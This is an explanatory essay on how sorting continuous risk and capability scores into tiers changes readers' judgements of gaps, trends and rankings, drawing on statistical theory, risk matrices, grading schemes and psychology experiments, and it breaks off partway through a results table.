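# How Tiers and Categories Change the Way Readers Judge Continuous Risk and Capability Estimates

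## What binning is and which judgements it can change

Many measurements reach the public as categories. People may see a forecast of "moderate" air quality rather than the amount of soot in a cubic metre of air, or hear that they have "fair credit" rather than the probability of default that a lender computed. Statisticians call this binning, which means cutting a continuous scale into intervals and replacing each value with the interval it falls in. Binning also appears in reports on artificial intelligence. The industry consortium MLCommons grades chatbots for safety from "Poor" to "Excellent" in its AILuminate benchmark, and the compilers of some AI leaderboards sort models' test scores into an "S tier", an "A tier" and so on.

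Before binning, the value is a continuous estimate, which can fall anywhere on its scale and has measurement error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. Binning divides the scale into intervals, called bins. A tier is a bin with a name and a place in an order, and a cut-off is the value at which one tier ends and the next begins. An evaluative label is a word or colour used to show how good or bad a number is. "Medium" only shows a number's place in the order, whereas "poor" or a red badge also marks it as bad.

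Suppose four systems score 19, 21, 39 and 41 on a risk scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. A reporter labels scores below 20 "low", scores from 20 up to 40 "medium" and scores of 40 or more "high". The systems at 19 and 21 are in different tiers although they differ by only 2 points, while the systems at 21 and 39 share a tier although they differ by 18. Psychologists call it accentuation when a reader judges items in different tiers to be further apart than their values warrant, or items in the same tier to be closer together.

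### Why reporters bin

One reason is the reader's limited attention. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, advises people who publish ratings of doctors and hospitals. A patient who compares ten doctors on eight measures has eighty numbers to take in, but most people can keep about seven things in mind, according to AHRQ's *Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?*. The agency recommends "evaluable" displays, in which a reader can quickly spot the high and low performers, and says they can increase up to fourfold the number of people who interpret comparative ratings accurately. That figure comes from a presentation at a 2006 user meeting and covers summary scores as well as tier labels, so it is a poor guide to the effect of binning alone.

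Readers also need help interpreting unfamiliar numbers. Few patients know whether a 9% risk of some outcome is good or bad. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a consensus review by fourteen researchers, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) warn that people tend not to use a number in their decisions when they don't know what it means. In one series of studies they cite, labels such as "poor" and "excellent" led people to make more use of figures on the quality of care, and led less numerate people to rely less on their mood, which was irrelevant to the decision. In the University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, the psychologist Ellen Peters similarly advises doctors to say whether a 6% risk counts as poor, or to give a comparison that shows whether it is high.

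A cut-off may also mark the point at which somebody has to act. AI developers' safety policies use capability thresholds this way, requiring further safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. If a policy requires the same safeguards for every score between 20 and 40, the person applying it does not need to distinguish 21 from 39. But a reader who tolerates risk only up to a score of 30 would accept a system at 21 and refuse one at 39, and could not make that choice if both were labelled only "medium".

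Finally, binning can reduce false precision. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* gives the example of a 55-year-old woman who could get a ten-year breast cancer risk of 2.1% from one online calculator and 5.05399% from another. Five decimal places are hard to take seriously when the calculators disagree by almost three percentage points. People found whole-number estimates more believable and recalled them better. But rounding to a whole number is already binning, with bins one point wide. False precision justifies bins about as wide as the measurement error, so it gives no reason to divide a 100-point scale into three tiers if the score is accurate to within 3 points.

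### What a reader can recover from tiers

How much binning harms a reader's judgement depends on whether the reader is judging how far apart two items are, how steeply something changes over time or space, or which item ranks higher. For each of the six pairs in the example, the table gives the gaps that a reader who knows the cut-offs could infer from the tiers.

| Scores | Tiers | Actual gap | Gap consistent with the tiers |
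| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 and 21 | low, medium | 2 | more than 0, less than 40 |
| 19 and 39 | low, medium | 20 | more than 0, less than 40 |
| 21 and 39 | medium, medium | 18 | 0 or more, less than 20 |
| 39 and 41 | medium, high | 2 | more than 0, at most 80 |
| 21 and 41 | medium, high | 20 | more than 0, at most 80 |
| 19 and 41 | low, high | 22 | more than 20, at most 100 |

Tiers are nearly useless for judging the size of a difference unless the items are at least two tiers apart. The first two rows look identical to someone who sees only tiers, although one gap is ten times the other. A reader who wants a single figure might reasonably assume that every item sits in the middle of its tier. Then 19 and 21 become 10 and 30, so a gap of 2 looks like 20, while 21 and 39 both become 30, so a gap of 18 disappears. Both estimates of the gap are wrong by 18 points. A reader who does not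 know the cut-offs can infer nothing about size from "low" and "medium".

Suppose the same four numbers are one system's scores in four successive quarters. The score rises by 2, then by 18, then by 2. The tiers run low, medium, medium, high, so a reader will probably think the score rose fastest in the first and last intervals, when it rose fastest in the middle one. The reader can still work out that the score rose by more than 20 points over the three intervals, an average of at least 6.7 a quarter (the true average is 7.3), and can tell in which quarters it crossed 20 and 40. More cut-offs would make the rate of change easier to judge, just as the many lines on a contour map let walkers judge a hill's steepness from how closely the lines are spaced.

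Order is the information that tiers preserve best. They put five of the six pairs in the right order and tie only 21 and 39. But those two scores are 18 points apart, while the tiers separate 19 from 21 and 39 from 41, which are almost equal. With a measurement error of 3 points, the true value behind the 19 could be 22 and the true value behind the 21 could be 18. A reader who ranks the "medium" system as riskier than the "low" one would then be misranking them, that is, placing one item above another when its true value is lower. The same error could not reverse the order of 21 and 39.

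Health communication researchers distinguish between tasks in a similar way. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, group experiments by what the reader has to do: take in one probability, judge the difference between probabilities, follow a trend over time, or combine several probabilities. A companion review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, also separates noticing or recalling a difference from picking out the largest or smallest and from placing a difference in a category such as "elevated". These distinctions are useful because a reader can correctly rank 21 above 19 but badly misjudge the gap. If an experiment on single values shows that a label makes a score of 21 feel more serious, the label may well also make 21 seem further from 19, but that has to be tested separately.

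### Tier alone, number alone, number with tier

A report can print "medium", "21" or "21 (medium)". Studies of tiers often compare only two of these formats, and which two they compare matters a lot.

Comparing "medium" with "21" tests the effect of replacing the number with a tier. Readers who see only the tier have less information, so even a perfectly careful reader will make the kinds of mistakes shown in the table. Comparing "21" with "21 (medium)" tests the effect of adding a tier to the number. Readers can still subtract 19 from 21, so if the tiers make the two systems seem further apart, missing information cannot be the explanation.

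In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words alone, numbers alone, and words with numbers in one experiment with 1,202 participants. They measured how well people's interpretations agreed with a scheme that assigns each probability word a range of numbers, like those organisations use to standardise expert forecasts. Both formats with numbers beat words alone on three measures of agreement, and people who saw numbers also discriminated better between low and high probabilities. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* concludes that words alone may lead patients to inaccurate estimates, and that combining words with numbers is more accurate.

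There is decent evidence against dropping the number. It is less clear whether putting a tier beside the number changes the reader's impression. Ancker and colleagues found only three usable results on adding words to a numerical probability, and they were inconsistent.

### Separating the cut-off from the label

Tiers add cut-offs to a scale, along with labels in the form of words or colours, and either could change a reader's judgement. In the example, moving the lower cut-off from 20 to 18 would put the system at 19 in "medium" with the one at 21, without changing the scores or the tier names. If the cut-offs instead stayed where they are and "medium" was renamed "elevated" or printed in amber, any resulting change in readers' judgements would be a response to the label.

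Many displays add boundaries and labels together. Peters, Dieckmann and Västfjäll (2009), in *Bringing meaning to numbers*, define evaluative meaning as the extent to which a reader can map an attribute onto a scale from good to bad. When they added boundary lines and evaluative labels to a graph, people made greater use of the numbers on quality of care. The lines and the labels may each have contributed to that result. Colours also have their own associations. In a restaurant experiment by Ellison, Lusk and Davis, dishes carried a red, yellow or green light according to their calories, and diners ordered fewer calories than when they saw the calorie numbers alone. Wang (2024), in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, points out that nobody had explained the cut-offs to the diners, who may have taken green to mean "healthy" in a wider sense.

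Wang's own design comes much closer to isolating the effect of the line. In one of seven experiments, 202 online participants imagined buying a yoghurt with as little sugar and fat as possible. Yoghurt A had 10 g of sugar and 3 g of fat per 100 g, and yoghurt B had 8 g and 5 g. The shop marked higher levels in dark blue and lower levels in light blue, and it stated its cut-offs. With cut-offs of 4 g for fat and 11 g for sugar, the yoghurts differed in colour only on fat, and 64.2% of participants chose A, which had less fat. With cut-offs of 6 g for fat and 9 g for sugar, they differed in colour only on sugar, and 19.1% chose A. Among participants who saw no colours, 35.8% did. The nutritional values were the same throughout. The shades of blue had little meaning of their own, but participants wanted less of both nutrients and knew that dark blue meant more. Wang expects a consistent shift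 in preference only where people can tell which side of the line is better, so an experimenter can remove the wording but probably not the reader's sense that one side is better.

Wording can mislead people who don't see a cut-off. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins. Those who saw the word "common" gave a mean estimate of 34.2%, more than three times the top of the official range, while those who saw the numerical equivalent gave a mean of 8.1%. For "rare", the mean estimates were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number. The study compared a tier alone with a number alone, and the difference mostly reflects the everyday meanings of "common" and "rare".

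The evidence is weaker for the effect of adding a verdict to a number. Trevena and colleagues cite a study in which the words "positive" or "abnormal" beside a test result changed people's sense of risk and their intentions more than the numerical result alone did. They caution that it can be unclear whether such a change is appropriate. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this amplifying effect as weak.

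### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical theory can show what information cannot be recovered when a report gives tiers without the numbers, and how often measurement error will put an item in the wrong tier. Because these results apply to every reader, including an ideal one, they cannot predict what actual people will conclude from "21 (medium)".

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a cut-off by moving it while keeping the numbers fixed. However, they tend to use small consumer choices, such as which yoghurt to buy, so researchers have to infer from people's preferences how far apart the products seemed. Experiments with risk and quality labels use more realistic material and can show how people interpret particular words and colours, but they often change the cut-offs and labels together.

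Maps and charts are well suited to studying steepness because the reader sees a whole field of values at once. But binning them conflicts with the "expressiveness principle" in visualisation design, that a display should show all the relationships in the data and no others. Three tiers violate both parts of this principle, because they hide the 18-point difference between scores of 21 and 39 and add a step between 19 and 21. In *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*, Padilla, Quinan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. Separate groups of people completed twelve tasks using the same terrain, shown either in continuous grey or in bands of 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres. The results may not carry over to a table of four scores.

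Field studies compare cases just on either side of a real cut-off, like the systems at 19 and 21. Because the cases are nearly alike, a jump in behaviour between them points to the tier, or to a rule or payment that depends on the tier, and the researcher has to work out which. A comparison at the cut-off doesn't show how people see 21 and 39. Reports on AI models are evidence of where developers and evaluators draw their cut-offs and whether they print the number next to the tier, but they contain no data on how people read them.

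## What statistical theory says is lost and gained

Anyone who sees only an item's tier has to guess the item's value. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the tier's mean. Most items differ from that mean, and statisticians measure the loss from grouping items into tiers by how far off these guesses are.

### How much a few tiers keep

The statistician D. R. Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made recommendations for values that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. "Information" has a narrow meaning here. Without tiers, a reader can only guess the overall mean every time, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance. A reader who knows the tier can guess the tier's mean instead. The information kept is the percentage by which this reduces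 the average squared error:

information kept = 1 − (average squared distance from the tier's mean ÷ variance of all the values)

The table gives results for a normal distribution with the best possible cut-offs. The last column gives the typical remaining error (the square root of the average squared error) in standard deviations.

| Tiers | Information kept | Typical error left |
| --- | --- | --- |
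| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.28 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tiers. But the percentages make tiers look more accurate than they are, because they refer to squared errors. If a test has a standard deviation of 15 points, five tiers keep 92% of the information but still leave the reader about 4 points off, compared with about 9 points for two tiers. The percentages also hold for the gap between two items picked at random, because the error in the gap combines the errors in both items.

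With three tiers, the best cut-offs are 0.61 standard deviations above and below the mean, which puts 27% of items in each outer tier and 46% in the middle one. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* likewise notes that large central groups are more efficient than equal-sized ones for normally distributed data. The difference is small, as three equal groups still keep 79%.

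A lopsided split loses much more information than an even one. Two tiers keep 64% of the information if the cut-off is at the mean, 44% if it is one standard deviation above and only 13% if it is two above. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), a paper on disease mapping, finds the same pattern with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. The loss is greatest when nearly everyone or nearly no one is above the cut-off. For a single normal measurement split in two, Fisher information about the mean gives the same percentages as above.

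These losses also affect research. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) compares Cox's measure with others, including the efficiency of a test for a trend. To detect a weak linear trend, a study that splits a normally distributed variable at its mean needs about 57% more observations than one that keeps the exact values. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that doctors need categories to make decisions but that statistical analysis does not require them.

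For scores spread evenly over a scale rather than along a bell curve, *Silence is golden, but my measures still see* calculates that two, three and five equal-width categories keep 75%, 89% and 96% of the variance. The "low", "medium" and "high" tiers from the earlier example, with cut-offs at 20 and 40 on a 100-point scale, would keep only 77%, barely more than two equal halves, because "high" is 60 points wide.

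Tiers hide any change that stays within one tier, as with the quarterly scores earlier, but the detail can sometimes be recovered. In *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023) trained image models on three coarse labels for an eye disease of premature babies. They converted the models' outputs to continuous scores and compared these with experts' ranking of 100 photographs by severity. The rank correlation was 0.84 for a conventional classifier and 0.94 for the best models. But the models were given the photographs, whereas someone reading a published tier usually has no other information.

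### Errors near a cut-off

Suppose the scores in the earlier example are no longer exact but have a standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of 3 points, and that the errors follow a bell curve. A system with a true score of 21 is a third of a standard error above the cut-off at 20. About 37% of the time, its estimate will fall below 20 and it will be rated "low". This falls to 16% for a true score of 23 and 2% for 26. A system at 30, in the middle of "medium", will land in the wrong tier less than one time in a thousand.

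Readers have the reverse problem. They see an estimate of 21 and want to know whether the true score is below 20. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, the probability is again 37%. If most systems score well below 20, the probability is higher, because an estimate of 21 is then more likely to be too high.

Tiers can reduce misranking when two scores are close. If two systems have true scores of 19 and 21, their estimates will put them in the wrong order 32% of the time. The tiers will do so only 14% of the time, because both estimates have to land on the wrong side of the cut-off. But the tiers will put the systems in the right order only 40% of the time and tie them in almost half of cases.

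For true scores of 21 and 39, the exact estimates are much better than tiers and will almost never be in the wrong order. With perfect measurement, both systems would be "medium". With a standard error of 3, their tiers can change from one report to the next. They land in different tiers 60% of the time, and 14% of the time one is "low" and the other "high".

More tiers keep more information but also put more systems in the wrong tier. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the two cut-offs misplace about 5% of systems. Ten tiers of equal width would misplace about 22%, although each mistake would matter less because the tiers are narrower. Reporters can't choose the number of tiers by minimizing the error rate, because a single tier would have no errors.

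A vague cut-off adds a further source of error. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One exposure class covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. It is unclear which class covers a situation that arises eight times a year. A borderline score can decide a component's safety class, and by Krisper's account moving from the strictest class to the next can halve the development effort.

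### Trends in the share above a cut-off

People also use cut-offs to summarise whole groups by the percentage of items above the line. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American states reported the percentage of students who were "proficient". The education researcher Andrew Ho described the limitations of this statistic in *The problem with “proficiency”* (2008).

Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and every student improves by 0.2 standard deviations. If the cut-off is at the old mean, the share of students above it rises from 50% to 58%. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the old mean, the share rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. The same improvement looks larger at the first cut-off in percentage points (8 versus just over 1) but larger at the second in relative terms (58% versus 16%).

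The change in the share of students above a cut-off depends on how many are close enough to cross it, and a bell curve is most crowded in the middle. This distorts judgements of how fast scores are changing. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, points out that if scores rise steadily, the share above the cut-off rises faster and faster as the peak of the distribution approaches the cut-off, then more slowly once the peak has passed it. A reader could mistake this for a programme that worked at first and then became less effective.

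Education Week (2008) describes a case from New York in which the average score rose by 2 points in each of three grades. The proficient share rose by 3 percentage points in 3rd grade and 9.5 points in 5th grade, but fell by 0.9 points in 8th grade. The 5th-grade share could have risen more than the 3rd-grade share because more 5th graders had scored just below the cut-off, but this can't explain the fall in 8th grade. A uniform gain can't reduce the share above a fixed cut-off, so the distribution of 8th-grade scores must also have changed shape.

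Gaps between groups can mislead in the same way. Ho credits Paul Holland with showing in 2002 that an achievement gap may widen at one cut-off and narrow at another. Suppose group A's mean is one standard deviation above group B's, and both groups improve by half a standard deviation, so the distance between their means stays the same. The gap in the share scoring above the cut-off grows from 34 to 38 percentage points if the cut-off is A's old mean, but shrinks from 34 to 24 if it is B's old mean.

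Ho found this problem in results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test used across the United States. Between 2003 and 2005, Arizona's 4th-grade reading results rose by 1 percentage point or fell by 2, depending on which of NAEP's three cut-offs he used. He recommends comparing years by the probability that a random student from the later year outscores a random student from the earlier one, where 50% means no overall change. This probability is about 56% for the improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, wherever the cut-off lies. Ho could estimate it from published tiers, but he left out states that reported fewer than three cut-offs because so few cut-offs gave too little information about the distribution.

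The share above a cut-off still has uses. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) calls it a clear, static measure that lets teachers compare how many students in different groups are above the line, but warns about using it to infer trends and gaps in students' performance.

### How risk matrices reverse an order

A single set of tiers based on exact measurements can tie two items but cannot reverse their order. Combining two sets of tiers can reverse it. A risk matrix, for example, crosses a tier for likelihood with a tier for severity and gives each cell an overall rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) noted that these matrices were popular in fields from terrorism to highway construction, but that little research had checked whether they improved decisions.

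Krisper retells one of his examples, which uses a matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency tier. An ounce of fuel is a "negligible" hazard, so the first leak is rated "medium". Ten pounds is at least "marginal", so the second is rated "high". But the first leak releases 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

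The order reverses because the two sets of tiers lose different amounts of detail. Small spills happen 840 times as often as large ones, but both are in the same frequency tier, so the tiers don't show that difference. Each large spill is 160 times as heavy as a small one, and the tiers do show a difference here because the two are in different severity tiers. The example assumes that harm is proportional to the weight of fuel. It also depends on what counts as one event, since an assessor who treated a week of small spills as a single event would give it a higher severity.

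Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains Cox's more general result about when the ratings in a matrix agree with a ranking by numbers. The theorem starts from the requirement that every risk in the top tier be larger than every risk in the bottom tier, where the size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Even this rules out a "high" cell that shares a side with a "low" one. Risk increases along the shared side, so a risk just inside the "high" cell at the side's lower end is smaller than a risk just inside the "low" cell at the side's upper end. The military matrix has no "high" cell beside a "low" one, but it can still rate the smaller of two risks "high" and the larger "medium", as it does with the fuel leaks.

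Krisper, following Cox, also warns that matrices can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely events tend to be less severe. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A matrix with one cut-off at 0.5 on each scale rates a risk "low" if it is below both cut-offs and "medium" if it is above one. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is "low", with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.065. Every "low" risk in this set has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so a reader would rank the risks more accurately by reversing the ratings.

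Krisper wants organisations to replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Organisations that already have numbers for likelihood and severity can remedy the reversals with a smaller change, by multiplying the numbers first and binning the result. That doesn't help assessors who have only a rough sense of either quantity, and matrices appeal most to them.

### Choosing grades to limit misranking

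The comparison of 19 with 21 showed that tiers can prevent some ranking mistakes by treating estimates as tied. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, turned this idea into a procedure for choosing grades. In an experiment, they sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large American companies, using names that signalled race and gender, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days. They graded 97 of the companies on the contact gap, which is how much more often, in proportional terms, a company contacted white applicants than Black ones.

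Each company's measured gap is a noisy estimate of its true gap. The economists first estimated the distribution of true gaps across companies by finding one that would explain the measured gaps after allowing for measurement error. They then combined this distribution with each company's own result to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible true gap given the data. This method is called empirical Bayes because the starting beliefs come from the data. It keeps an extreme but imprecise result from counting too much.

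They used the posteriors to calculate, for every pair of companies, the probability that the first discriminates more than the second. They then scored the decision to rank a pair. A correct ranking scores λ points (a number between 0 and 1), a wrong one loses 1 point, and a tie scores 0. If the probability that a ranking is correct is *p*, ranking the pair has a positive expected score when λ*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + λ). They set λ at 1/4, so a mistake loses four times as many points as a correct ranking gains, and a pair considered alone needs a probability of more than 80% to be ranked.

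They also derive λ from a simple model of the audience. Suppose everyone follows the grades, but when two companies tie, some readers already know which is better and the others choose at random. A wrong ranking then misleads the informed readers, who would have chosen correctly if the companies had tied. The 80% rule is best if 60% of readers are informed. If none are, the best rule is to rank every pair in the more probable order.

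Pairwise bets can contradict one another. In an example based on one in the paper, companies A, B and C have posterior means of 2, 1.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and higher values mean more discrimination. The probability that A is worse than C is 92%, so they should have different grades. But the probability is only 74% for A against B and 78% for B against C, so each of those pairs should tie, which would force A and C to tie too. The best compromise is to put A and B in the worse grade and C in the better one. This means taking a slightly unfavourable bet on B against C to keep the good bet on A against C.

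For the whole set of companies, the procedure chooses the grades that minimise this quantity:

(1 − λ) × expected share of pairs misranked − λ × expected rank correlation

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. When λ is 1, only the correlation matters, and each company generally gets its own grade. When λ is 0, all companies get the same grade. The economists first ran the procedure with only each company's own results. They then added information about its industry, because industry accounts for more than half of the variation in contact gaps.

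| | Company results only | With industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades | 3 | 4 |
| Expected share of pairs misranked | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Expected rank correlation | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Variation in contact gaps explained | about 25% | 70% |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |

The misranking rates are low partly because the grades leave many pairs tied. A misranking rate of 3.9% and a rank correlation of 0.21 imply that about 25% of pairs are in the right order and 71% tie. Among the ranked pairs, about one in seven is in the wrong order. With industry information, about 43% of pairs tie and about one in ten of the rest is in the wrong order. The grades that use industry information are therefore more reliable when they rank two companies, even though they misrank a larger share of all pairs.

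The procedure takes only order into account, but the grades also differed a lot in level. Without industry information, the average contact gap was 24% in the worst grade and 3% in the best. A few grades can also be enough when the true values form clusters. When Kline and colleagues applied the method to the first names in the experiment, it produced two grades. These strongly predicted whether a name was distinctively white or Black, and allowing more grades added little.

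The misranking rates depend on the statistical model, which assumes that the size of the true gap is unrelated to the precision of its estimate. The rates also tend to be too low if the distribution of true gaps is poorly estimated, although a simulation based on the main application found only a small bias. The economists' report card also gives a full ranking, an estimate of each company's contact gap and a measure of its uncertainty, so readers don't have to rely on grades alone.

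### Why a certifier may withhold exact scores

Kline and colleagues could test companies without their permission, but many certifiers need a firm's cooperation, and a firm may refuse if the certifier would publish a mediocre score. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that such a certifier may inform the public better by publishing less detail.

In the model, each firm knows its own quality and wants consumers to think highly of it. Applying for certification takes time and trouble, and the certifier measures quality perfectly. Consumers judge an uncertified firm by the average quality of all uncertified firms. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the burden of applying is equivalent to a loss of 0.4 in perceived quality.

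If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 will apply. A firm at exactly 0.8 gains nothing by applying, because its score minus the cost of 0.4 equals the 0.4 that consumers assume for an uncertified firm. With a pass mark of 0.5 and no published scores, consumers estimate certified firms' quality at 0.75 on average and uncertified firms' at 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost, so every firm above the pass mark applies. An "honors" scheme publishes exact scores only for the best firms. If the pass mark is 0.4 and exact scores start at 0.8, a pass without a score raises consumers' estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, which just covers the cost.

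| Scheme | Firms certified | Expected squared error | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 | 49% |
| Pass-fail | 50% | 0.021 | 75% |
| Honors | 60% | 0.011 | 87% |

The last column uses the same measure as the table for the bell curve. Exact scores give full information about the firms that apply, but in this case four in five don't apply. Pass-fail keeps more information than exact scores only when the cost of applying is above about 0.31. At a cost of 0.1, exact scores keep 99% of the information and pass-fail keeps 75%. The honors scheme beats both at any cost below 0.5 in this example. But if low-quality firms are much more common than high-quality ones, pass-fail can be the most informative scheme when the cost is high.

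The argument holds only if certification is voluntary and consumers work out what kinds of firm would apply. It implies that mandatory labels will be more detailed than voluntary ones, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen found some support for this among environmental labels in OECD countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. But five mandatory labels are a small sample, and governments may have other reasons for demanding detail.

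## Laboratory experiments on differences across an imposed cut-off

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes wanted to know whether sorting people into groups leads others to exaggerate the differences between the groups. To test this on something simpler than people, they asked participants to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the next shorter one (*Classification and Quantitative Judgement*, 1963). Some participants saw the letter A beside the four shorter lines and B beside the four longer ones. Others saw the letters assigned to lines at random, or saw no letters.

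*Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the average lengths, in centimetres, from a later reanalysis. The control row combines participants who saw random letters with those who saw no letters.

| | Four shorter lines | Four longer lines | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual length | 17.48 | 21.23 | 3.75 |
| Estimates, control | 17.76 | 22.20 | 4.44 |
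| Estimates, letters matching length | 17.29 | 22.63 | 5.34 |

The matching letters widened the gap by 0.90 cm, or about a fifth. The control estimates are the right baseline because people exaggerated the gap somewhat even without useful letters.

Accentuation has two parts, which psychologists call contrast (between categories) and assimilation (within a category). Tajfel and Wilkes claimed some evidence for both, but the evidence for assimilation is weak. Krueger and Clement point out that the experimental participants judged neighbouring lines with the same letter to be no closer in length than the control participants did. In *Category Boundaries and Category Labels*, Foroni and Rothbart (2011) also conclude that the data support contrast at best.

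Other researchers had trouble replicating the result. Corneille, Klein and colleagues (2002) suggested a reason in *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*. They had Belgians and Americans estimate the lengths of lines in either inches or centimetres, and the letters had a stronger effect on people using the other country's unit. Foroni and Rothbart describe this result more strongly, saying the effect appeared only with unfamiliar units. Either way, people relied more on the letters when they were less sure how to express what they saw. Most readers of an AI risk score are probably also unfamiliar with its scale.

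### Temperatures across month boundaries

Temperature changes gradually over the year, and months divide that change at arbitrary points. Krueger and Clement asked 177 students at Brown University to estimate the average high and low temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 days of the year. Some pairs of days eight days apart fell within the same month, and others fell on either side of a month boundary. For 85% of students, the estimates changed more across boundaries than within months. The students knew the local climate well, with an average correlation of 0.91 between estimated and actual temperatures.

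The researchers also compared the estimates with weather records. In the warming half of the year, 97% of students overestimated the change across month boundaries. This is weaker evidence for an effect of the boundaries than it seems, because the recorded temperature happened to fall by an average of 0.15 °F across them and rise by 2.42 °F within months. A student who imagined steady warming would also have overestimated the change across boundaries. Comparing the students' estimates with one another avoids this problem.

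In a second experiment, 188 students estimated high temperatures for days in March, April and May, spaced three days apart. About half of them judged all three months and the rest judged only one. Among the students who judged all three, estimates for neighbouring days differed by an average of 2.74 °F when the days were in different months, but by only 0.71 °F when they were in the same month. The recorded differences were 0.95 °F and 1.16 °F respectively. Only two of the 29 steps between neighbouring days crossed a month boundary, but they made up 22% of the rise that these students estimated for the whole period.

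Krueger and Clement then tested whether the boundary itself had an effect. They fitted a straight line to each student's estimates for the middle of a month and extended it to the days near the boundaries. The estimates for those days fell close to the line. The students' estimates rose too slowly within each month, and the shortfall appeared as a jump between months. Assimilation therefore explained the whole effect, whereas Tajfel and Wilkes had found contrast with little sign of assimilation.

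When people estimate one item at a time, reduced differences within categories are hard to separate from exaggerated differences between them. Foroni and Rothbart note that pulling two neighbouring items on opposite sides of a cut-off towards the centres of their own categories necessarily pushes them apart.

### Words on a visible scale

People who estimate temperatures from memory have to fill in what they don't remember, but Foroni and Rothbart kept the items in view. Their three experiments, with a total of 650 students, used nine drawings of women's bodies, ordered from very thin to very heavy. Students rated how similar pairs of drawings were and estimated each woman's weight. They then repeated both tasks, in most cases after the researchers had divided the scale into three equal parts.

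Dividing the scale with tick marks alone had no significant effect in any of the experiments, but adding labels did. Participants rated drawings with the same label as more alike, and their weight estimates moved further apart across the cut-offs. The evidence that labels exaggerated differences across the cut-offs was weaker in the similarity ratings than in the weight estimates. The words "anorexic", "normal" and "obese" generally had more effect than "below average", "average" and "above average", but the milder words also had some effect when the researchers pooled the experiments. The effects were small, accounting for between 2% and 8% of the variance in the main statistical tests.

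Cut-offs can change people's choices without any words. In Wang's yoghurt experiment, shades of blue showed people which side of a cut-off was better, and moving the cut-offs changed what they chose. A tick mark doesn't show which side is better and is easy to ignore, so the tick-mark result is not strong evidence that only words matter.

### Moving a cut-off while the numbers stay visible

Wang's seven experiments come closest to a report that prints "21 (medium)", because participants saw the exact numbers with their categories and knew the cut-offs. In the first, 193 people imagined renting one of two studio flats. Studio A was 500 square feet and 4 miles from the city centre, and Studio B was 400 square feet and 2 miles away. Some participants read that a rental website called studios "large" above 450 square feet and "close" within 5 miles, which made both studios "close" but only A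 "large". In this group, 61% chose A. Others read that the cut-offs were 350 square feet and 3 miles, which made both studios "large" but only B "close", and 29% of them chose A.

Wang had told participants to look for a studio that was as large and as close as possible, so they may have liked seeing those instructions repeated in the labels. The yoghurt experiment used colours instead, which largely removed that explanation, and it produced a bigger swing of 45 percentage points. The table shows how moving the cut-offs affected choices in the other experiments of this type. Each row compares cut-offs that put the two options in different categories on the named option's stronger attribute with cut-offs that did so on its weaker one.

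| Option | Chosen when cut-offs separate its stronger attribute | Chosen when cut-offs separate its weaker attribute | Swing in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger studio | 61.0% | 29.0% | 32.0 |
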